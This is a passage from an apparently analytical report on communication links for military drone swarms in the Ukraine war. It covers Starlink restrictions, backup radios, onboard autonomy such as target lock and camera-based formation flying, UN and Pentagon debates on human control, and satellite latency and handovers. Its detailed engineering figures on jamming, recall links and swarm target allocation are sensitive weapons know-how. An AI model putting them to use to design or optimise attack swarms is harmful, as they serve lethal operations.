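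A backup can also fail because it takes on too much traffic. Suppose ten drones each send 5 Mbit/s of video over a satellite link, the link drops, and the software moves all 50 Mbit/s to a 10 Mbit/s mesh. Every second adds 40 megabits to the queue, or four seconds of delay. Position updates for all ten drones need only 20 kbit/s, but they are useless if they wait behind the video. Here the loss of the first link causes the second to fail, unlike in a common-cause failure, where one event disables both. Lerouvillois, in *Starlink disruption exposes limits of Ukrainian battlefield reliance on U.S. private company*, recommends planning low-bandwidth fallbacks for drone control in advance. In this example, that would mean having the software drop the video, or cut it to a few still images, before it switched links.

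### The search for alternatives in October 2026

Ukraine had to test its backup links in October 2026, when restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's service for government and military users, made links drop on fast-moving drones. On the first day, recorded hits on Russian equipment were 71% below the previous month's average, according to an open-source count cited in Kuragina's *Tethered to Starlink* (2026). One day is a small sample, but a fall of that size suggests that few units could switch to an equally good link overnight. A drone battalion told Militarnyi, "We all knew that sooner or later this day would come," and added that some systems work without Starlink (*Restrictions on Starlink*, 2026).

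Makers and units have since considered several replacements. The Ukrainian company Militech Group offered a high-power LTE modem for drone control, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Українська Militech Group розробила LTE-модем для керування безпілотниками в умовах обмеження Starlink* (2026). Beskrestnov had recommended LTE modems with external antennas during an earlier scare over Starlink, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Prioritizes Developing National Satellite Communications System*. More power and a better antenna let a drone connect to a working mast from farther away, but they don't help where the enemy runs the network.

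Wild Hornets, which makes interceptors that hunt Shaheds, began to reconsider launching them from other drones, according to Vivdych (2026) in *Starlink slowdown makes Ukraine’s Shahed-hunting drone maker rethink air-launched interceptors*. Its spokesman pointed to interest in the European satellite operator Eutelsat. Eutelsat's OneWeb network is already available in Ukraine, but Stepanets (2026) notes in *How Can MANET Reduce Dependence on Starlink?* that it can serve far fewer terminals than Starlink, and that most of these are more expensive, heavier and less capable. Mobile networks, cable and ground radio relays exist in many places, but each covers only its own area.

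Stepanets, who publishes on military communications as SkyLinker, prefers to connect the links that units already have. At present, a position that loses its satellite terminal goes offline even if a neighbour's terminal works 100 m away. A local mesh would let it use the neighbour's. This helps when a terminal is destroyed, but if the provider restricts the whole service, every terminal in the mesh is affected. The mesh then needs at least one other kind of outside connection, such as a cable or a phone mast. Russian units turned to similar tools after losing Starlink in February 2026. A military blogger quoted in Kyiv Independent's *Don't believe in fairy tales* wrote at the time that they were "pulling out mesh networks".

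Some Ukrainian forces may already combine methods. *Ukraine may be using an Israeli-designed, Italian-made satellite* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes reports that strikes on the Kerch bridge used relay drones together with a terminal for European satellites. The arms maker Fire Point has found ways to hit distant targets without SpaceX, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's Fire Point finds Starlink alternative for strikes inside Russia* (2026). This is less of a breakthrough for targets inside Russia, where Starlink has never been available to Ukrainian forces, according to a specialist at a Ukrainian military charity who spoke to Militarnyi. Hitting moving vehicles in occupied territory without SpaceX is harder, because the pilot needs live video.

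Altman (2026) concludes in *Major Ukrainian Arms Maker Rethinking Future Reliance On Starlink* that every alternative to Starlink has "massive drawbacks". Kuragina also finds no full replacement for Starshield and considers a mix of links and more autonomous drones the most realistic answer. Tucker and Lawrence (2026) report in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* that Ukraine's NATO allies were looking for their own workarounds by 1 December.

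### When a recall order is enough

One could object that most of these drawbacks concern video, which a backup doesn't have to carry. If the backup can still transmit a command to turn back, the operators keep control of the most important decision.

A 50-byte recall order, including a code that stops the enemy from faking it, takes four seconds to send at 100 bits a second. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 110 m in that time. Spreading the signal over 2 MHz improves the ratio of signal to jamming by a factor of 20,000. In the earlier example, with a 100 W jammer 30 km from the operator, the order would stay stronger than the remaining interference until the drone was about 2 km from the jammer, long after video had failed.

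A recall link works only if it survives whatever stopped the other links. A destroyed post can't send even a slow signal, so a second post needs the codes and a transmitter. The drone also needs enough battery and a way to navigate home. A one-way attack drone may have neither, and recalling it then means crashing it in a field.

The harder problem is deciding what a drone should do when it hears nothing. Silence could mean that the operators have no new orders, or that the enemy has blocked one. If the drone carries on, jamming can prevent a recall, but if it turns back unless it receives a regular "continue" message, jamming can send the whole group home. Planners have to choose between these responses before take-off, even with a faster backup. Turning back is safer where civilians may have entered the area, while carrying on is easier to justify when the target is a fixed military site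 that the operators have already checked.

A recall order also doesn't help the swarm finish its mission. Ten drones that lose their inter-drone links can all obey an order to return, but that order doesn't help them divide up new targets or replace a lost relay. To do that, they need a link fast enough for coordination messages, or software that can coordinate them without one.

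## How far onboard AI can replace a link

If each drone could navigate, keep its place in the group and choose its target without communicating, the swarm would not need a link that jamming could cut, and the first premise of the satellite argument, that swarms need communication, would be wrong. Onboard software can already do some of this. But a drone without a link has only the information its crew loaded before launch and what its sensors pick up in flight, and governments disagree about how much it may do on that basis.

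### Finding the way by camera

A drone that navigates without satellites or landmarks drifts off course. An undetected crosswind of 5 m/s pushes it 300 m sideways in a minute and 18 km in an hour. Visual navigation corrects this drift by comparing camera images of the ground with stored satellite images and taking the drone's position from the best match. US Tomahawk cruise missiles have used a version of this method since the 1980s.

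Memory no longer limits visual navigation. An image of a strip of ground 200 km long and 10 km wide, at one metre per pixel, has 2 billion pixels and fits on a memory card. Flying height matters more. With a 60-degree lens, a photograph from 300 m shows ground about 350 m across, often enough to include a road junction or the edge of a wood. A photograph from 50 m shows only 58 m, which may be nothing but crops. Flying low to avoid radar therefore makes visual navigation harder, and over water, snow or fog there may be no visible landmarks. Visual navigation doesn't require any messages, so in clear weather a swarm can reach its area without a link.

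### Target lock

Target lock replaces the control link for the last part of an attack. The operator marks the target on the video, and software stores the pattern of pixels inside the mark. In each new frame, the software finds the closest match, steers to keep it in the centre, and updates the pattern as the target appears larger. Smoke or a tree can break the match. The mark can also slide off a vehicle onto the ground beside it if each update takes in a little more of the background.

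The camera largely determines how early a drone can lock on to its target. If a cheap camera spreads a 90-degree view over 640 pixels, a 7 m tank seen from the side is 14 pixels long at 200 m, the distance in Auterion's demonstration. At 3 km, the distance WarBirds gives for its software, the tank is one pixel long, which is too small for the software to match. A camera with a 10-degree view and 1,280 pixels would show the tank 17 pixels long at 3 km, but the drone would have to point that camera accurately. At 100 km/h, a lock at 200 m covers the last seven seconds of the flight, enough to get past a row of trees or a small trench jammer. A lock at 3 km covers the last 108 seconds and helps against much stronger jammers.

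Kateryna Bondar's 2025 study for CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, says autonomous guidance raises the success rate of attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. Jajcay's records from Donbas suggest a smaller gain. If target lock had saved every drone his team lost to enemy jamming, and those drones had done as well as the rest, the team's success rate would have risen from 43% to 62%. The real gain would be lower, because the software can help only if the video lasts until the pilot has found a target.

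Videos of strikes on Russian jammers suggest that at least one drone locked on from outside the jammed area, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Russia's Guarantor Jammer Points to a New Tactical Threat to Starlink-Enabled Drones*. It is unclear how common target lock has become. *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026) reported that pilots still flew most drones in the war in June 2026. But a pilot can fly most of the way and leave the last seconds to software. Drones that choose their own targets are rarer. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say armed forces have used them in a few cases but not widely.

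### Keeping formation by camera

Cameras can also replace some of the messages between drones. *Vision-Based Drone Flocking in Outdoor Environments* (Schilling, Schiano and Floreano, 2021) describes a test with three quadcopters that exchanged no messages and carried no markers. Each had cameras covering all directions. An onboard neural network found the other drones in the images, a tracking program estimated their relative positions and velocities, and a flocking rule turned these estimates into steering commands. The researchers labelled the training images automatically by filming a flying quadcopter with a fixed camera and subtracting the background.

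The three drones flew safely as a group despite cluttered backgrounds and difficult light. This is good evidence that the method works outdoors, but a group of three avoids one of the main problems of a large swarm, which is that nearby drones block the view of those behind them.

Distant drones are also harder to see and locate. In the 640-pixel camera above, a drone 30 cm across is 12 pixels wide at 10 m and about one pixel wide at 100 m. If software judges distance from apparent size, an error of one pixel shifts the estimate by almost a metre at 10 m. At 50 m, the same error could produce an estimate anywhere between 35 and 85 m. The drones must therefore stay close together or carry better cameras.

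Lights on drones make them easier for their neighbours to find. In *Bio-inspired compact swarms of unmanned aerial vehicles without communication and external localization*, Petráček and colleagues (2020) flew drones outdoors that used cameras to locate one another by their ultraviolet lights. An enemy with a similar camera could look for the same lights.

### Dividing targets in silence

Suppose ten drones reach an area with ten equally valuable targets, and each drone picks one at random. Each drone has a 9/10 chance of not picking a given target, so the chance that none of the ten picks it is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. On average, about 3.5 targets are left unattacked, 3.9 get one drone each and 2.6 get two or more. With 100 drones and 100 targets, about 37 are left. Ranking the targets can be worse than choosing at random, because if all ten drones run the same software and it ranks one target highest,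 they all attack that target and leave the other nine.

Planners who know the targets can assign one to each drone before launch. With ten drones and ten targets, a link then adds little. If the enemy shoots down three drones on the way, three targets go unattacked whether or not the other seven can communicate, and a link could only affect which three.

Spare drones make the link more useful. Suppose 15 drones set out for the ten targets and each has a 30% chance of being shot down on the way. Without links, five targets have two drones assigned and five have one, and on average about two targets go unattacked. If links let the survivors divide up the targets again on arrival, for instance by auction, the average falls to about 0.5.

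When planners know only the area the targets are in, the drones can follow a rule instead. Drone 1 takes the westernmost target, drone 2 the next one to the east, and so on. This works as long as every drone sees the same targets. If a tree hides one of the first seven targets from drone 7, it miscounts and attacks target 8 along with drone 8, and no drone attacks target 7.

### What only a message can bring

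Better software cannot replace a link when the drone needs information its sensors can't detect. A fuel depot looks the same an hour after a ceasefire as it did an hour before, so a drone relying only on its sensors will act the same way in both cases.

New orders and recalls depend on these facts, and more of them can change during a longer flight. A drone that cruises at 180 km/h takes five and a half hours to reach a target 1,000 km away. By then, friendly troops may have captured the site, or commanders may have found a more important target.

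A drone's camera can sometimes show that another drone has already destroyed a target. A burnt-out truck is easy to recognize, but a tank may look intact after its crew has abandoned it, and smoke may hide an undamaged one. A mistake either wastes a warhead or leaves a working tank in place.

A drone also can't work out what only another drone has seen. If a reconnaissance drone spots a convoy behind a ridge, a bomber on the near side can't find it by analysing its own images. Drones can learn only a little by watching one another. Russian V2U drones react when a member of the group disappears, but they can't see whether a missile, a fault or a tree was responsible. Drones could flash coded signals at one another, but that would be a communication link too.

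### Approval before launch and intervention in flight

An operator who approves a target before launch can judge it only on what is known then. With a working link, the operator can check the target again just before the strike and call the strike off. Suppose civilians arrive at a site at random, once every two hours on average, and stay there. The chance that some have arrived since the last check is 8% after ten minutes and 39% after an hour. A drone that can fly to the site and hit it without a link may therefore still need one for its use to be lawful or acceptable.

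The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who decide by consensus, have debated how much human control autonomous weapons need. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that international forums had no agreed definition of these weapons, but a group of government experts in Geneva agreed on a working description that September. The group's earlier draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. Target lock would probably fall outside this description, since a person selects the target.

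The chair of the group made a similar distinction in a session that the United Nations transcribed automatically. A weapon counts as autonomous if the people planning an attack name only a category of target, such as tanks, and the system decides which ones to attack, but if the planners pick out a particular enemy formation, they have chosen the targets themselves. By this distinction, a swarm that searches a zone in radio silence would normally count as autonomous.

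Most of the 2025 draft's measures for human control do not require a link:

| Measure in the 2025 draft | Can a drone comply without a link? |
|---|---|
| A person assesses the legal obligations | Yes before launch, but nobody can reassess the attack in flight |
| Limits on target types, area, duration and number of attacks | Yes, if planners set them before launch |
| No significant change to the mission without a person | Yes, if it keeps to its original orders |
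| Timely deactivation "and/or" self-deactivation | Yes, with a timer or a boundary; an operator's order needs a link |

The "and/or" in the last measure matters most. A drone that disarms itself after 40 minutes or at the edge of a zone would comply without receiving a signal, but it could still hit the wrong target before then. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to keep in the text both the ability to deactivate a weapon and assurances that only a person can change its target.

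The draft also prohibits the use of these weapons when their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regards this as an application of the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. This requirement could be harder to meet than any of the measures in the table for a drone that flies for hours out of contact.

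Delegates disagreed over whether people must be able to intervene throughout an operation. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records Singapore's objection to a proposal that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout. Singapore argued that this contradicted the idea of autonomy, and that nobody could intervene usefully when air defences have only seconds to react. Israel wanted wording that did not suggest continuous supervision. Canada said that people could exercise control before or during an attack, depending on the circumstances. The ICRC agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon, but insisted that people must control its effects in each attack. Singapore's point is persuasive for air defence but much weaker for an attack drone that spends an hour flying to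 its target.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to their chair in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Russia said that each state should decide on its own forms of control. The review conference ended on 21 November with a decision to develop rules within two years. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The decision leaves open whether the rules will be binding, so it does not yet oblige any army to keep a link to its drones.

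The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. If an autonomous weapon cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get further input from an operator, and without a link it can only break off. Under the original 2012 version, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft lost contact, it was not allowed to choose targets that no operator had selected.

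The 2023 directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, Breaking Defense reported when the directive was released. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) interprets it as requiring that people be able to intervene and override the system "when necessary". That would often require a link, but the word "appropriate" in the directive leaves room for systems that people approve only before launch. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions.

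Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. China's account says the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks includes that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Even if both governments keep to the agreement, a human who approves a target before launch could count as being involved.

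A working link does not guarantee careful judgement either. According to the Lieber Institute, operators in Israel's campaign in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds on each target that the Lavender system suggested. At that pace, one person would need 200 seconds to check targets for ten drones, and a drone flying at 100 km/h covers 5.6 km in that time. If all ten arrived together, most would have to circle and wait, or strike on an old approval.

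### Whether jamming drives autonomy

The war in Ukraine can be read as evidence that jamming pushes armies towards autonomy. A drone that needs its pilot for the whole flight fails when it loses the link, so better jamming makes onboard software more valuable. Target lock and the V2U, which apparently has no operator link to jam, both fit this explanation well. Inside Unmanned Systems predicts that onboard autonomy will matter more wherever drones cannot rely on a satellite connection.

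Jamming may instead make commanders less willing to delegate decisions to drones. If they cannot recall a drone or update it when friendly troops move, they have a reason to allow it less freedom. The spread of optical fibre in Ukraine's National Guard supports this view, because fibre avoids jamming and keeps the pilot in control. Cost may explain part of that choice, since fibre also gives a clear picture without expensive software.

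Ukraine's plans for AI do not call for drones to stop transmitting either. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told Hunder that he wants a single system to recommend decisions at every level from frontline units to strategic command. Such a system would need more data from the front, and therefore more communication.

Both readings can be right because they concern different decisions. Jamming gives armies a strong reason to let software finish an attack on a target that a person chose seconds earlier. Letting a drone search for targets after it has lost contact is much riskier, especially near civilians or friendly troops. Russia seems to have accepted that risk with the V2U. Comparing heavily and lightly jammed sectors could show whether jamming itself leads to such decisions, but neither side publishes the necessary figures.

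A swarm needs very little communication to attack a fixed military target that planners have already checked. It needs more when targets move, when spare drones have to fill gaps, or when commanders insist on being able to call off the attack. A short message is often enough for the first two cases, but an operator who has to look at the target again needs at least a still image, sent from wherever the drone is.

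## How a satellite link changes the geometry

A satellite link also needs line of sight, but its path runs upward, where there are far fewer obstacles. The Starlink Mini, a small terminal that some Ukrainian attack drones carry, can reach satellites inside a cone 110 degrees wide, according to Intelsat's *FlexMove LEO SL for Government* (2024), a reseller's brochure. If the terminal lies flat, the lowest of these satellites are 35 degrees above the horizon. A 15 m tree blocks a path at that angle only if it stands within about 21 m of the terminal. In an earlier example, a drone 20 km away had to climb to nearly 190 m for its radio path to clear a 50 m hill near the operator's mast. With a satellite link, the same drone could fly at 3 m, and the hill would not block any of the cone as long as the drone stayed more than about 70 m from the summit.

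The horizon also matters far less. A satellite 550 km up is within the antenna's field of view for every level terminal within about 670 km of the point beneath it, so one satellite can serve two terminals more than 1,300 km apart. A chain of drones flying at 100 m would need about 15 relays to cover that distance.

A satellite link helps an attack drone most at the end of its dive, when trees near the target would block the signal from a distant mast. A drone 2 m above the ground and 10 m from a row of 15 m trees loses only the satellites below 52 degrees elevation on that side. If another satellite takes over quickly enough, the pilot keeps the video feed until impact.

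### The path of one command

Suppose that the operator and the drone both have Starlink terminals. A command to turn left then travels roughly as follows:

1. The operator's terminal sends it up to a satellite.
2. The satellite sends it down to a ground station. If no ground station is in view, it first passes the command by laser to another satellite.
3. A cable carries it to a point of presence, a site where Starlink's network joins the internet.
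4. The command goes from there to the point of presence assigned to the drone, and on to a ground station.
5. The ground station sends it up to the constellation, and the satellite serving the drone sends it down to the drone's terminal.

Video takes the same route in the opposite direction. SpaceX does not publish how its network routes traffic, so this outline relies on the measurements and patents that *Software-Defined Internet Integration of Satellite Networks (SDISN)* (Menth, Flüchter and Haala, 2026) compiles. The paper concludes that a terminal's traffic always passes through its assigned point of presence, whichever ground station carries it. A command may therefore travel through another country even if the operator stands next to the drone. The point of presence in Sofia, for example, serves users in 29 regions of Europe, Asia and Africa.

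The lasers make this possible where no ground station is nearby, such as far out at sea. Each satellite has three, which carry up to 200 gigabits a second, according to Starlink's *Satellite Technology*. A detour of 1,000 km adds 3.3 milliseconds by laser and about 5 by optical fibre, because light is slower in glass. If a ground station fails, the satellites can pass its traffic to another one. Military users may also want to keep their data off foreign cables, and Menth and colleagues propose a design that would keep it inside the constellation. Starshield may already work that way, but SpaceX keeps such details secret.

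A terminal that moves to another region gets a new internet address, which breaks any connection using the old one. On a long flight, the drone's software must therefore be able to reconnect by itself.

### Low orbit against geostationary orbit

Radio waves take about 4 milliseconds to travel up to a satellite at 550 km and back down. For a geostationary satellite, 35,786 km up, the same trip takes 239 milliseconds. The real delay is longer because equipment has to process the data and wait for a turn to transmit. In the United States, the median round trip between a Starlink router and the internet took 25.7 milliseconds at peak hours in June 2025, according to Starlink (2025). Menth and colleagues cite an earlier independent study that found 40 to 50 milliseconds. With a terminal at each end, the delay roughly doubles to between 50 and 100 milliseconds, and a drone at 100 km/h flies 1.4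 to 2.8 m in that time. The camera and screen add further delay before the pilot sees the effect of a command.

*Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025), a survey of drone networks, gives a round trip of 500 to 700 milliseconds for a geostationary link. A drone flying at about 100 km/h covers 14 to 19 m in that time. A pilot can still follow a road or circle a target with this delay, but would struggle to hit a moving truck without target lock.

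Distance also weakens the signal. The geostationary satellite is 65 times as far away, so the signal arrives about 4,200 times weaker (36 dB more path loss). Its operator can make up for some of this with very large antennas on the satellite, and the user has to make up the rest with a bigger dish, more power or a lower data rate.

| | Low orbit | Geostationary orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 550 km | 35,786 km |
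| One trip up and down | 4 ms | 239 ms |
| Typical round trip for one terminal | 25–50 ms | 500–700 ms |
| Path loss at 14.25 GHz, satellite overhead | 170.3 dB | 206.6 dB |
| Position in the sky | Crosses it in minutes | Fixed |
| Satellites needed for constant coverage | Dozens to thousands | One per region |

A geostationary satellite stays at a fixed point in the sky, so the terminal never has to change satellites, and one satellite covers about a third of the Earth. But all geostationary satellites are above the equator. From 48 degrees north, the latitude of central Ukraine, none is more than about 35 degrees above the horizon, and the highest is due south. A steep slope south of a drone could block the highest one, and the others are lower still. Starlink, by contrast, has over 11,000 active satellites, and a terminal in Ukraine has 20 to 60 of them in its field of view at any moment,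 depending on its tilt, according to *EW vs Starlink* (Stepanets, 2026).

### Steering a beam without moving parts

Even to a satellite in low orbit, the path loss is 50 dB higher than on the 10 km drone link at 2.4 GHz from the earlier examples. The terminal makes up for part of this by concentrating its signal into a narrow beam. The Starlink Mini measures about 30 by 26 cm, and an ideal antenna of that size makes a 14 GHz signal roughly 2,000 times stronger in one direction. The beam is about 4 degrees wide. A satellite passing overhead moves 0.8 degrees a second, so it would leave a fixed beam within a few seconds.

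The Mini follows the satellite with a phased array instead of a motorised dish. The array is a flat panel of many small antennas that all transmit the same signal. When they transmit at the same moment, their waves add up straight ahead, and when each transmits slightly later than its neighbour, the waves add up at an angle. With antennas half a wavelength apart, a delay of a quarter of a cycle, or 18 trillionths of a second, turns the beam by 30 degrees. Electronics can change these delays almost instantly, so the terminal can follow one satellite and then jump to another on the other side of the sky.

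To calculate the delays, the terminal needs its position, its orientation and the satellites' orbits. The position usually comes from satellite navigation. The orientation is harder to track on a drone than on a roof. When a drone banks by 30 degrees, the cone tilts with it, and the terminal loses a satellite that was 40 degrees from the vertical on the side the cone tilts away from. Satellites near the edge of the cone also give a weaker link. They are about 890 km away and the panel faces them at a slant, so the signal is only about a fifth as strong as with a satellite directly in front of the panel.

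### Changing satellites every few minutes

A satellite crosses the cone of a level terminal in at most about three minutes, but Starlink reviews which satellite serves each terminal every 15 seconds, at the same moment worldwide. A SpaceX patent cited by Menth and colleagues describes a central controller that sends out these assignments five to ten minutes in advance. Each review interrupts the connection for about 50 milliseconds, even when the terminal keeps the same satellite. A drone flying at 100 km/h travels 1.4 m in that time, and its pilot would hardly notice the interruption.

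Unplanned changes between satellites disrupt the link more than scheduled ones. Zhao, Baude and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Starlink Network Performance under Vehicular Mobility with Dynamic Beam Switching*, drove about 500 km through the American Midwest with a terminal on the roof of a vehicle. When an obstacle hides the satellite, the terminal can switch to another one without waiting for the schedule. In one case, a bridge caused an outage of about a second and the terminal switched. The new satellite gave only half the data rate, and the link did not recover until the next scheduled change, although the road ahead was clear. The network prepares for a scheduled change by briefly sending the data through both satellites, which it cannot do for an emergency switch.

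Turning and diving can take satellites out of a drone's view, as driving under a bridge does for a car. The road test suggests that a sharp manoeuvre may interrupt video for a second and then reduce its quality for several more. More satellites should help. Zhao and colleagues also monitored a fixed terminal surrounded by trees. Obstacles blocked it about 10% of the time in 2024 and less than 1% in December 2025. They attribute the drop to the denser constellation and to software that switches satellites before the view is lost.

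### Why small drones got terminals only recently

Large military drones have used geostationary satellites since the 1990s. The American Reaper carries a motorized dish in its bulging nose, but such a dish is far too big and heavy for a quadcopter. Iridium, a low-orbit network of 66 satellites, needs only small antennas, but its phone-type links carry too little data for video.

Sending video from a small drone by satellite required a constellation dense enough to keep a nearby satellite in view, and a cheap, light antenna that could follow it. SpaceX launched its first production Starlink satellites in 2019. The Starlink Mini followed in 2024 at $599 and weighs 1.1 kg without its stand, Notebookcheck reported. Earlier Starlink terminals weighed several kilograms with their cables and router.

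*Experimental Evaluation of a UAV-Mounted LEO Satellite Backhaul for Emergency Connectivity* (Figaro, Rossato and colleagues, 2026) reports the best public test of the Mini in flight. The test, in Sicily, used an eight-rotor drone that can lift 10 kg. After 27 minutes, the drone had 9% less charge left than without the Mini. The Mini draws 25 to 40 watts, so it accounted for at most 18 of the roughly 120 extra watt-hours the drone used. Most of the extra energy went into lifting the Mini's weight. The link carried about 30 megabits a second from the drone to the satellite, enough for six high-definition video streams. The round trip usually took less than 50 milliseconds but rose to as much as 140 about every 13 seconds, and the link sometimes failed in fast manoeuvres. The weather was clear and the drone hovered or flew at 20 m, so these results are close to the best to expect.

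On smaller drones, the terminal's weight leaves less for the warhead. The F5, the small Ukrainian drone mentioned earlier, can carry 1 kg in total, less than a Mini weighs. A heavier model, the Ptashka-17, has its own terminal and a 1.5 kg warhead, according to InternetUA's *Україна представила новий FPV-дрон, що використовує Starlink для керування через супутниковий зв’язок* (2026). The maker says it sends stable video from tree lines, deep ravines and built-up areas, has a range of 70 km and can fly for at least 50 minutes. At its cruising speed of 85 km/h, it covers 71 km in 50 minutes, so the stated range is about as far as the battery can take it one way. An ordinary radio-controlled FPV drone would usually lose its link before its battery ran out.

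### A terminal on every drone or one gateway

Every drone in a swarm can carry its own satellite terminal, or one gateway drone can carry a terminal and connect the others through a local mesh. The table compares the two arrangements for ten drones that each send 5 megabits of video a second, using the Mini's price and weight. Intelsat rates the Mini's upload speed at 8 to 25 megabits a second or more.

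| Ten drones | Terminal on every drone | One gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Terminals | About $6,000 and 11 kg | About $600 and 1.1 kg |
| Power for terminals | 250–400 W | 25–40 W |
| Live video streams | Ten, if the network has room | One to five, or six at the speed measured in Sicily |
| Delay between two drones | About 25–50 ms, through the ground | A few ms if they are in direct range |
| Distance between drones | Not limited by the link | Limited by the mesh |
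| Loss of one drone | The other nine keep their links | All lose the outside link if it is the gateway |

Using a gateway saves money and weight, particularly when the attack drones fly only once. The gateway can stay high and level, where its view of the sky is best, and return after the attack. The attack drones need only a mesh radio, which they would probably carry anyway. The mesh still needs a clear path, but the satellite link shortens the stretch that terrain can block from tens of kilometres, between the operator and the swarm, to perhaps a few, between the gateway and the other drones. In the Sicilian test, the local link was the Mini's built-in Wi-Fi, and a laptop on the ground lost it beyond 200 m. A mesh radio would reach much further, though a jammer on the ground could still attack it.

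The gateway is also an obvious target. If each drone has a 30% chance of being shot down and the losses are independent, the swarm has a 30% chance of losing its outside link with one gateway, 9% with two and 2.7% with three. A third gateway adds only $600 and 1.1 kg, so a few gateways look like a better choice than one or ten. Extra gateways don't help if the satellite network itself fails.

Giving every drone a terminal does not remove the need for a mesh either. According to the 2025 survey of drone networks, satellites support real-time coordination of swarms over large areas. The delays are short enough for dividing up targets, where a second hardly matters. But the tight formation in the earlier example allowed a delay of only about 50 milliseconds, and messages sent through a ground station would use up most or all of that even without a handover. Messages between two geostationary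 terminals through a ground station would take at least 477 milliseconds, too long for any of the six-drone networks in the earlier table at unit gain.

Research on these designs often assumes a better link than the tests found. *Toward Secure Communications for a UAV Swarm with Movable Antennas in SAGIN* (2026) models a swarm whose drones each have satellite links, and assumes there are always enough satellites to keep every drone connected. *Adaptive Multi-UAV Relay Deployment Framework in Satellite Aerial Ground Integrated Systems* (2026), which models gateway drones, assumes that frequent handovers do not affect the reliability of data transmission. Figaro and colleagues, however, recorded occasional lost packets as well as the delays, and suggest that handovers may cause the losses.

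Even a link that stays up can be too slow to use. In *Multi-Connectivity for UAVs*, Baltaci, Meer and colleagues (2026) flew one drone near Munich with a mesh, a private 5G network and a low-orbit satellite link all running at once. On the ground, the mesh carried over 30 megabits a second with a delay of 5 milliseconds, while the satellite link carried about 5 megabits a second with a delay of 150 to 200 milliseconds. After a break, the mesh reconnected within seconds, but the satellite link needed a few minutes. In flight, the drone sent 10 megabits a second and never lost contact completely, but the data arrived in bursts, with almost nothing coming through in between.

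This happened partly because there was too little capacity once the mesh was out of range, and partly because the receiver had to deliver all data in its original order. Packets that arrived quickly over the mesh had to wait for older ones still coming through the satellite. Delivering data in order makes sense for a file, but a pilot needs the newest picture and can do without a missing older one. Swarm software should therefore discard old video and keep position messages on the mesh for as long as the mesh works.

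### Starlink on Russian drones

Nearly all the combat evidence on satellite links concerns drones that each had a human pilot. According to Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?*, Russia began experimenting with Starlink on drones in 2024, with little success at first. Use rose sharply in late 2025 and January 2026. Russian forces mounted Starlink terminals on the Molniya, a cheap plywood drone used against targets behind the front, and by mid-January on the BM-35, which resembles a small Shahed. Full-sized Shaheds carried them too.

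On 27 January 2026, three Shaheds, reportedly carrying Starlink, attacked a passenger train in Kharkiv region with 291 people on board. Euromaidan Press' *How Starlink made Russia's drones deadlier* and Lapaiev's *Ukraine Responds to Russia's Starlink Use* (2026) both report six deaths. Counts from the first hours may be lower because experts needed DNA tests to identify the remains. Lapaiev sees evidence that Starlink may also have guided drones in an attack on Ukrainian helicopters that month and in a 1 February attack that killed 12 miners on a bus.

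A Shahed on a preset route can hit a station but not a train somewhere along the line. The choice of targets therefore supports the reports of live control, although a mesh or a mobile-phone modem could also have provided that control. An aviation engineer told Euromaidan Press that only a single-digit percentage of Russian drones used Starlink, but they caused the most damaging hits. That is one man's estimate, and Russia probably saved its scarce terminals for the most valuable targets, which would make the Starlink drones' results look better.

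Russia lost this access in February 2026, when SpaceX restricted service in Ukraine to registered terminals. Russia's own Gonets satellites carry about 19.2 kilobits a second and need a large antenna, according to Lapaiev. A 5-megabit video stream would need about 260 such links. One link could just carry position messages for nine drones, but the messages could arrive far too late because Gonets has so few satellites.

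### Ukraine's strikes behind the front

Ukraine has used satellite links on a much larger scale. According to Kuragina, its drones have hit thousands of vehicles, crossings and air defence systems in the Russian rear since the spring of 2026. Most of these "mid-strike" missions use Starlink, according to *Russia tries to jam Musk’s Starlink systems to counter Ukrainian drones* (Hunder, 2026). They target supply lines, fuel stores and command posts dozens of kilometres behind the front, and have caused fuel shortages in occupied Crimea. *Ukraine’s Drones Were Hit by a 10-Day Starlink Speed Limit*, published by the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media, gives their range as up to 200 km.

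At that distance, a low-flying drone on a mesh radio would need relays over occupied territory. A drone with Starlink needs no relays, and its pilot can sit anywhere with a connection. Direction-finders near the front then have no control signal from the pilot to locate, but someone still has to launch the drone within range of the target.

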